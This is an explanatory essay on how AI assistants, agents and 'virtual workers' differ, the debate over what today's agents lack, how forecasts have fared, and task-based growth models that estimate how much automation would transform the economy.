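# From AI assistants to virtual workers: what separates them, which tasks matter for the economy, and what each costs

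## Assistants, agents and virtual workers: what the terms mean

An AI *assistant* helps a person do their work. The person decides on each step, accepts or rejects the software's suggestions, and stays in charge of the result. A *virtual worker* would be an AI system that can do the computer-based work of a trained person with no more supervision than that person needs. *Agents*, which fall between the two, are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal on their own, using software tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Companies already sell assistants (often under the name "copilot") and agents. People disagree about how close any agent comes to being a virtual worker, and about what would happen to the economy if many agents did.

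These products run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A model alone can only read and write. An agent also needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and a loop in which to act. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do office work, programming and research, calls the scaffold a "harness". In the loop it describes, the scaffold gives the model the instruction, the current state of the files and a record of earlier steps. The model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and feeds the result into the next round. Providers usually charge by the *token*, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent that repeats the loop two hundred times, rereading much of the same material, can therefore cost far more than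 a chatbot that answers one question.

### One month-end close, done three ways

Suppose an accountant at a small manufacturer has to close the books for March. She must match the ledger against the bank statement, add March costs that have not yet been billed, look into any balance that seems wrong, and give the finance director a set of figures. The ledger shows €4,200 less than the bank statement because a clerk entered a supplier payment twice, and the March electricity bill has not arrived.

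With an assistant, the accountant runs the close herself. She downloads the two lists, gives them to the assistant and asks where they differ. The assistant finds the repeated payment and suggests a correcting entry, which she checks against the supplier's account and posts. Nothing in the two lists points to the electricity bill, so she has to think of it herself.

If she uses an agent, she is involved only at the start and the end. She writes an instruction (reconcile the March bank account, draft the corrections, post nothing without approval) and grants access to the ledger and the bank's website. The agent fetches the statement, matches several thousand lines, traces the difference and drafts the entry, but she is still responsible for the figures. The agent may well catch the missing bill too, if her instruction mentions unbilled costs. If it does not, the bank account still balances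 and the agent reports success, so the error remains until she notices it.

A virtual worker would need no instruction in March, because the monthly close would be its standing duty. It would start on the right day, notice that the usual electricity charge was missing, write to the supplier, and enter an estimate in the meantime. It might ask the finance director one question, such as how to treat a disputed customer claim, and apply the answer in April without asking again. The director would set the aim and review the figures, as with a human accountant. But if the close went wrong, the director and the company would carry all of the blame that they now share with the accountant, because software has no bonus, job or licence to practise that it could lose.

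The bank reconciliation is a *task*, a piece of work with a result. The accountant's *job* is all the tasks she is responsible for, including answering the auditors' questions and explaining to the sales manager where the budget went. Xu and colleagues name two things that make a job harder to hand over than a task. *Work persistence* is the degree to which a responsibility stays open after the agent has delivered something, through approvals, waiting periods and outside events. *Work openness* is the degree to which the agent must find the relevant files, facts and rules as it works because nobody specified them beforehand. A reconciliation with both lists attached is low on both. A year of month-end closes is high on both, so an agent could do each part of the close well on request and still be unable to do the accountant's job.

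### Where the idea of a virtual worker comes from

The idea developed from attempts to define how capable AI would have to be to remake the economy. Holden Karnofsky gave the usual standard in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Similarly, *transformative automation* is automation that changes output or growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

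Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the same organisation, needed a more precise definition to forecast when such AI might arrive. In her report, she considered a single model, many copies of which would together have "at least as profound an impact" as the Industrial Revolution (quoted in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*). In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she said this meant growth would become ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%.

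Cotra's virtual worker is an example of a system that she thought would be enough to transform the economy. She asked Filan to picture a "virtual human" that could handle the whole range of a remote employee's work "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly" as the employee. She thought such a system was "not quite necessary", since a real one might have gaps in some areas, be superhuman in others, and still transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, adds that a close substitute for "an arbitrary human" would probably have to learn new skills on the job as efficiently as a person does, because it would keep meeting work that its training did not cover. She estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in virtually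 all language-based jobs.

Her two routes to transformation were replacing workers across the board and building an "automated scientist/engineer" that speeds up research. Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays on Cold Takes also centre on automating science and technology.

The best-known name, "drop-in remote worker", comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Remote work* here means work that a person can do entirely through a computer. According to one reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had in mind a system with an expert's skill, and contrasted "an AI substitute for a remote worker" with a far smarter ChatGPT. "Drop-in" adds a condition that Cotra's definition lacks, which is that an employer should be able to take on the system much as it takes on a new hire, without rebuilding its procedures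 first. The term sets no condition on speed or price, though few employers would use a system that cost ten times a worker's salary.

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described something more modest: a software engineering agent that can eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. Altman called it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker". A trained engineer does not need that much supervision, so by the stricter definition it is a capable agent but not a virtual worker. Altman argued that such agents would be important because of their number and falling cost. He asked readers to imagine a thousand or a million of them, and wrote that the cost of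 using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.

Altman's description is already partly out of date. Xu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code support work that runs over several days and sessions, given suitable orchestration. Altman's co-worker therefore no longer differs from products on sale in how long it can work. It still differs from Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's because it needs supervision.

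All three descriptions are of something like an employee, but automation may not take that form. In January, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) called existing "virtual employees" primitive compared with what the role demands, and added that such systems may have to compete with "inhuman collections of software". For example, a matching program, a forecasting tool and an agent that writes to suppliers might together do all of the accountant's work, even if none of them could do the whole job alone.

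### Scales of autonomy

These systems can also be sorted by how much they leave to the user. Such scales predate language models, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Feng and colleagues keep the agent's model, tools and request the same and vary only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

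| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and carries out the research, calling on the agent for summaries, searches and code suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it, and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences and requests changes, but cannot take over the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear a blocker, such as a login screen, or to sign off an important action |
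| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off, with no other means of control |

Assistants belong at level 1, where Feng and colleagues say the "copilot" metaphor fits. But product names don't reliably indicate a product's level. By early 2026 Microsoft was describing a GitHub Copilot that drafts a feature, runs the tests and revises its code after failures. The scales also use terms differently. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reviews, the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user, and "agent" applies only to a fully autonomous system.

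The larger problem with the Knight scale is that it does not measure the quality of an agent's work, the range of work it can do or its price. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low on the scale if its developer makes it ask before every action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic ranks high if it runs unsupervised in the background. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If autonomy is a design decision, the reason could be developers' caution as much as any limit on what agents can do.

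Level 5 does not define a virtual worker either, because the user at that level is an observer who cannot give the agent any input. Good employees ask for advice on some matters and approval on others, and do the rest on their own. Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to the idea, though they have not run it. The test starts an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen standard. If the least involvement the agent needs to succeed were no greater than a trained person needs on the same work, the agent would meet the supervision part of the definition.

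### Helping with a task and automating it

When software helps with a task, a person gets more done per hour but still has to spend time on the task. Automating the task frees that time for something else, though nearly always not all of it, because someone still has to instruct the agent and check and correct its work. The human time and money this takes are the *review cost*. If an accountant needs three hours to check a reconciliation she could have done herself in three hours, the agent has saved her no time.

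The same software can automate a task and help the person whose job contains it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of the job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, starts from this remark and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents. The lawyer has more time to understand the client's objectives and test a strategy, which improves the service.

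History gives this some support. Cotra notes that technology has already taken over most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farming, and that, as she understands it, this had little or no long-term effect on the share of people who can find employment. But farm workers could move to other work, much of which machines could not do. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), earlier machines mainly replaced physical effort and complemented human thought, while AI increasingly substitutes for cognitive work. Amodei's 10 percent protects the lawyer only while software cannot do it. A virtual worker, by definition, could do that part too, at least where it needs no physical presence.

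Economists have begun to build the distinction into their models. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), compare AI that can produce work on its own, as a "co-worker", with AI that can only give advice. How much either kind can do also depends on how much work requires physical presence. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that people can do about 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely. These include nearly all of the month-end close, except for counting the stock in the warehouse.

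### What is missing, which tasks count and what the work costs

The missing electricity bill suggests that today's agents may lack some abilities a trained employee has, such as noticing what nobody mentioned and applying in April a lesson learned in March. These could be deep limits of the technology or gaps that better scaffolds and more training will close.

How much automation changes economic growth depends on which tasks machines do as well as how many. If software did all the matching and drafting in bookkeeping but a person still had to approve every set of books, approval would be a *bottleneck task*, one that still needs people and so limits the gain from automating everything around it. Counting automated tasks can therefore overstate the gain, because the slowest task limits the overall pace.

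A fair comparison between the cost of an agent and that of a person who does the same work to the same standard has to include the agent's token bill, the wages of whoever instructs it and checks its work, and the cost of the mistakes they miss. The token bill is the easiest of these to measure.

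## Arguments about what today's agents lack

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". Most people who write about virtual workers agree that such a gap exists but disagree about its cause. Some think the models are capable enough but lack tools. Others think that models cannot learn as an employee does, that they have been trained too little on the work employers pay for, or that the obstacle is the organisations that would use them. The cause affects how soon the gap could close, since a missing tool might arrive with the next product release, while a change in how firms assign responsibility could take decades.

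### Able models that lack tools, context and time

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean supplying the equipment that models lack. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read the company's documents or met the team. He thought the model already had the raw ability to do a fair part of many jobs but lacked the background that an employee picks up in the first month. Developers might supply that background just by giving the model a great deal of text to read. The model also needed to be able to use a computer as people do, with email, calls and ordinary applications, and it needed time to think. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, hundreds of thousands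 of tokens would correspond to a working week and millions to several months.

His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's agent tasks, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the released version 20%, and the same model with further training, tools and a better scaffold nearly 40%. The early scores had therefore badly understated what the model could do. But the scores don't show that better training, tools and scaffolding would also close the remaining 60% gap.

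*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, similarly describes coding agents that are unreliable at first but work more and more like employees as developers improve them. People who run AI laboratories often express similar views. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that he now expects AI research to become automated from end to end, a view he said he held reluctantly.

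Aschenbrenner wrote that he would be wrong if unhobbling did not go far enough and left the world with expert chatbots instead of expert co-workers. Much of the equipment he listed is now available, so this can be partly tested. Early testers of GPT-6 Astra reported in Latent Space that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, one billion tokens is about eighty years of full-time thought, though this is generous because an agent rereads the same material many times. The testers nonetheless likened its work to that of a junior AI engineer. In software, at least, agents no longer seem to lack time to think. Agents still lack the experience a new hire gains in the first month, and Aschenbrenner may have been too optimistic in thinking that a lot of reading could replace it.

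### What learning on the job means technically

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training and normally leaves fixed once the model is on sale. If the finance director from the month-end close tells the agent how to treat a disputed customer claim, her answer does not change the weights, so it must be stored somewhere else for the agent to apply it in April.

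During a session, the answer stays in the *context window*, the text the model can take in at one time. Models learn from this text in the sense that it changes what they do next. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which used a dictionary and a grammar book to learn a language that is absent from the internet. But the window holds a limited amount of text, and each new session starts with an empty one.

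The scaffold can also save notes, for example by writing the director's rule to a file in March and putting the file into the window in April. Coding agents do something similar within a long session by *compaction*, which replaces the record so far with a summary. The summary keeps only what the model selects. Patel (2025), in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, described Claude Code undoing an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

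The remaining option is to keep training the model after its release, so that experience changes the weights. In a reply to Patel's essay, an *AI 2027* co-author described how this might begin, with the developer adding a round of training every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. Such training needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad, and models need far more examples than people do. New training can also damage old skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, considers this forgetting "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed discuss their company's attempt to build agents that never stop learning. Continued training also creates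 a commercial difficulty, because the provider must either maintain a separate version of the model for each employer or let one shared model absorb what it learns inside all of them.

### Whether notes are enough

Patel bases his case that notes are not enough partly on his own attempts to hand work over to models. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and got better. A model improved during a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but then lost what it had learned. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next one. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than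 a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though software could do many of the tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view by asking when he would give an agent work as he would an employee or intern. In an October 2025 conversation with Patel, quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents could not yet do such work and that the "year of agents" would more likely be a decade. He listed more defects in agents than Patel did, including weak computer use and a general lack of intelligence, as well as the inability to remember what someone had told them.

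Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this was a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He argued that a model could already give him useful advice on format if someone organised all his posts and their readership figures for it. He expected better management of such material in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the comments. He argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that further training could do the same for a model. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also thought agents failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, since at the time they could not match a software engineer who had three hours.

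Much of this depends on how much of an employee's knowledge someone could write down. The rule about disputed claims fits in a sentence, but the accountant might be unable to explain how she tells a late invoice that is only a nuisance from one that means a supplier is in trouble.

Products in 2026 have mostly relied on notes and better scaffolds. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, an October interview, the head of AI at Arca describes financial work in which agents have persistent memory and a purpose-built scaffold, and a single workflow can span days. This gives Lambert some support, though jobs last much longer than that. Patel (2025) predicted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-like continual learning would take another five to ten years. In November 2026 he still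 thought that missing learning abilities held the models back.

He has also said that success would be an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. If an agent with fixed weights and good notes managed that, his diagnosis would be wrong.

### Practice on a wider range of work

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks for AI, argues that agents lack the right training data. In a post that Patel quotes, the company said free internet text was enough to teach models language but not to make them reliable agents. It compared training agents today to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. People have published vast amounts of finished writing but very few records of how they worked, such as which files an accountant opened and what made her suspicious.

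The remedy is to give models practice in simulated workplaces. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how these are made and used. A data company picks a narrow line of work, such as buying foreign companies with borrowed money, and hires an expert in it to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and marking criteria. Laboratories buy thousands of these *environments*. Their models attempt the tasks repeatedly, and training reinforces what earned high marks. The post puts the size of the industry at $10 billion.

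Patel thinks this spending undermines the case for virtual workers arriving soon. He argued in December 2025 that if models were about to learn on the job, nobody would need to train them in spreadsheet skills beforehand. He gave the example of a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but pointed out that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small judgements to make that day. A good counterargument, which Patel partly accepts, is that a developer has to teach a skill only once for every copy of the model to have it. Prior training therefore makes sense for browsers and other common tools, but less sense for the habits of one company.

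Evidence about data in general gives Mechanize some support. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do that work without an expert from each occupation. The study also concerns text prediction, so the result may not apply to practice at using software.

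It would count against this diagnosis if an agent learned an unfamiliar trade as fast as a person does, with no environment built for it, since a lack of broad practice would then not be the obstacle. It would also count against it if each new environment improved agents only at its own trade, so that no amount of practice prepared them for a surprise. Sutton expects something close to this second result, because he believes the world is far more complex than any simulator.

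Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind, still does not forecast a short timeline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said he disagrees with colleagues who expect faster progress mainly about how far AI can improve itself with a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data. He put the chance of a long run of such improvement within three years at 10 to 20%.

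### Organisations, liability and checking

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as people and institutions change their habits. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the building and the work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. They think people's jobs will increasingly consist of directing and checking AI, and that the economic transformation will take decades.

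On this view, even an agent that never made an error in the month-end close would not simply replace the accountant, because the directors would still be responsible for the accounts and the auditors would still ask who had checked them. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the related point that better capabilities may do less to lower many such barriers than people often assume.

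Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope". He borrows a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who observed that skilled immigrants join an economy without waiting for its institutions to adapt. Patel argues that a true virtual worker would be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's whole message archive in minutes and the employer could copy one that worked well. The comparison leaves out liability, which an immigrant accountant, unlike software, can share.

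His other argument is that AI laboratories earn far less than knowledge workers, who are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the gap at four orders of magnitude, though OpenAI's annual revenue rate of about $20 billion at the time makes it closer to three. But revenue would be low either if agents could not do the work or if they could and firms were slow to let them, so we cannot tell from revenue alone which explanation is right.

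Aschenbrenner combined the two positions. He thought companies would have to rebuild their procedures around half-capable agents, and many would not have finished before drop-in workers made this unnecessary. The economic gain could then come rather suddenly.

If firms in regulated professions handed whole jobs to agents within a few years of agents becoming able to do them, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Programmers have already adopted agents faster than "decades" might suggest. Anthropic's annual revenue rate from Claude Code was over $500 million in September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by April 2026, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. But programmers can test whether code works and can usually undo a bad change, while auditors and surgeons have no equally easy check.

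### How the forecasts have fared

Several of these people have given dates for what they expect. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, also gave dates when he spoke to the news site Axios in April 2025. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken gave Patel theirs shortly afterwards.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | An agent that joins a company like a new remote employee | 2027 |
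| Clinton, April 2025 | AI "virtual employees" in company networks, with their own memories, roles and accounts | April 2026 |
| Douglas and Bricken, 2025 | An agent that collects the receipts, chases the invoices and files a tax return | End of 2026 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds on an agent that does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds on AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
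| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that one could employ like an intern | About 2035 |

Clinton's forecast is the only one whose date has passed. Companies were selling "virtual employees" by January 2026, but *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* rightly called them primitive compared with the role itself. He correctly predicted the type of product but expected it to be independent too soon. The tax forecast has a few weeks left. The testers of GPT-6 Astra say they saved tens of thousands of dollars in "personal finance cleanups", which is related to taxes but isn't the same as filing a return.

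People in Clinton's position are typically a little early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Forecasters with the best records on geopolitics had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. In the same proportion, Clinton's one year would become one to three, and his virtual employees would arrive between April 2026 and April 2028.

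*AI 2027* makes more predictions that can be checked. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be able to order a burrito or add up a budget and would impress people in demonstrations, but would bungle tasks in practice and struggle to find users. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, judged this largely correct. They estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. The best score on a standard test of repairing software was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, compiled by an outsider, broadly agrees with their assessment. In spring 2026 it listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and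 the rest as emerging or not yet testable.

*AI 2027* (as copied by Bmann Consulting) describes a scenario in which AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The Astra testers' comparison with a junior engineer, and their habit of running 20 to 50 agents at once, are consistent with the scenario's claims about capability. Testing its claims about jobs would require employment data.

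The forecasters' own dates moved later and then earlier again. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that AI could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that the AI-driven part of that speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. invertedpassion cautions that Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the data, and that a company about to sell shares benefits if its progress appears to be accelerating. The figures also describe AI research, so extending automation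 to all white-collar work depends on what automated researchers discover.

Patel now thinks that AI could take that step. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build a system that has it. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, with little sign that it could pose deep questions of its own. He thinks the same persistence will work in AI research, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. He still thinks that today's models lack a child's ability to learn, but no longer thinks that people must be the ones to work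 out how to build it. Greenblatt had already guessed in his 2025 comment that AI research would be fully automated before AI matched the best people at learning on the job.

Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam. Patel considers quickly mastering an unfamiliar game one of the main things that people can do and current models cannot. If Erdil's prediction comes true without separate training for each game, it will be evidence against both Patel's and Mechanize's accounts of what is missing.

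## Growth models: how much work must be automated

An agent that could close a company's books and file its tax return would save that company money. How much richer it would make the whole country depends on how much work of that kind there is, and on whether output from the rest of the economy's work can grow too. Economists study this with *task-based models*, which treat everything the economy produces as the result of tasks that either people or machines (including software) can do. Firms use whichever costs less, so a task is automated once a machine can do it for less than a person.

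There are two common ways to add up the gains from AI in a growth model. One multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. The other starts from the bottleneck tasks that people still have to do after automation.

### Share of the work times the saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 1% of all costs in the economy and software makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same as before for 0.2% less, or about 0.2% more at the old cost. Hulten's theorem shows that multiplying a task's share of costs by the percentage saved is roughly right for small savings in a competitive economy, regardless of how the task combines with other work.

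Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the whole economy. His estimate, which first circulated in 2024, was that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's work and make it 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year, in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

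Both numbers come from research on AI that predates agents. Acemoglu got the 4.6% by combining an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work with an estimate from a computer vision study that firms would find about 23% of such work worth automating within ten years. He based the 14.4% on experiments in which people using early AI assistants saved 27% of labour costs on average, on tasks where labour makes up a little over half of the cost.

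Agents could raise all of these inputs. An agent with a browser and access to a ledger can take on tasks that a chatbot cannot, and falling prices make more of them worth automating. An agent that finishes a task also saves most of the worker's time, minus the time spent reviewing the result. If firms found half of the exposed work worth automating and saved 60% of the labour on it, 10% of the economy's work would become about 32% cheaper, a gain of 3.2%. That is nearly five times Acemoglu's figure but still far from an industrial revolution. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his result.

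*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a version of the rule with newer inputs. It separates the work that AI could affect from the share of that work that people or firms actually do with AI. Its 2030 figures are assumptions, with no probabilities attached.

| | Work AI could affect | Proportion of it done with AI | Fall in cost | GDP compared with no AI |
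|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 26–36% | |
| 2030, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | +1.6% |
| 2030, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | +8.3% |
| 2030, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | +32% |

By the same rule, the mid-2026 figures imply that AI has so far raised productivity by about 0.3%. In the scenarios, GDP rises by more than productivity because firms that hand work to AI also invest in more machines to do that work. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and the economy is growing by 15% a year in 2030, about half the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

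### When the remaining tasks set the limit

Simple multiplication is accurate only for small savings. If bookkeeping became free and unlimited, a company would gain little from ten times as many sets of accounts, and it would still need people to make and deliver its products. The size of its gain would depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The usual formula for total output Y is:

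Y = (w₁y₁^r + w₂y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tasks' importance weights, which add up to 1. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another entirely. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even when some tasks become unlimited.

If σ = 0.5 and we ignore capital, then r = −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(w₁/y₁ + w₂/y₂ + …). An economy might have three equally important tasks (design, manufacture and delivery), with 100 people working on each. If the work of 100 people counts as one unit, Y = 1. If software then supplies unlimited design, the design term falls to zero and Y = 1/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.5, even if the 100 designers do no other useful work. If they split equally between manufacture and delivery, each of those tasks has 150 people, and output rises to 2.25 times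 its old level.

With 90% of the tasks automated in this way, output is 10 times as high if the displaced workers stay where they are. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, those tasks have 10 times as many workers as before, and output is 100 times as high.

In general, if AI makes a share s of the work unlimited, measured by cost, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) when workers stay in place. When they all move, it is multiplied again by 1/(1 − s), which is the increase in people per remaining task. The results depend heavily on σ:

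| σ | A third automated, workers stay | A third automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain in output comes late in automation. At σ = 0.5, if no workers move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all work doubles output. Automating half of what remains doubles it again, so going from 50% to 75% adds twice as much output as the first 50% did.

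The formulas also give a rough estimate of how much automation would be transformative. An economy that doubles every two and a half years, as in Cotra's definition, is sixteen times larger after a decade. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to automate 75% of work for that growth if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks, and 94% if none did. At σ = 0.3, the figures are 86% and more than 99%. These calculations leave out new machines and inventions, which would lower the required share. They also treat AI work as free and unlimited, which raises the estimated gain from automating any given share.

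Displaced workers fall between the two extremes. Korinek and colleagues divide the workforce into cognitive occupations and all others, and calculate that in ordinary times only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move from one group to the other. Switching, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, even though wages in the other occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI.

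### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Jones and Tonetti put σ at 0.3, based mainly on research into how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

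They also point to the share of national income that goes to owners of computing, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so that share should have grown enormously if computing could easily replace other inputs. This is good evidence that more computing alone does not remove other limits. It is weaker evidence about agents, because computers took over new kinds of task slowly during those decades and a virtual worker might take over many at once.

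With σ = 0.3, the gains from even drastic automation look small. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does, with infinite productivity, half of the work people now do, which accounts for about a third of GDP. GDP rises by less than a fifth. But this calculation assumes that the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 80%.

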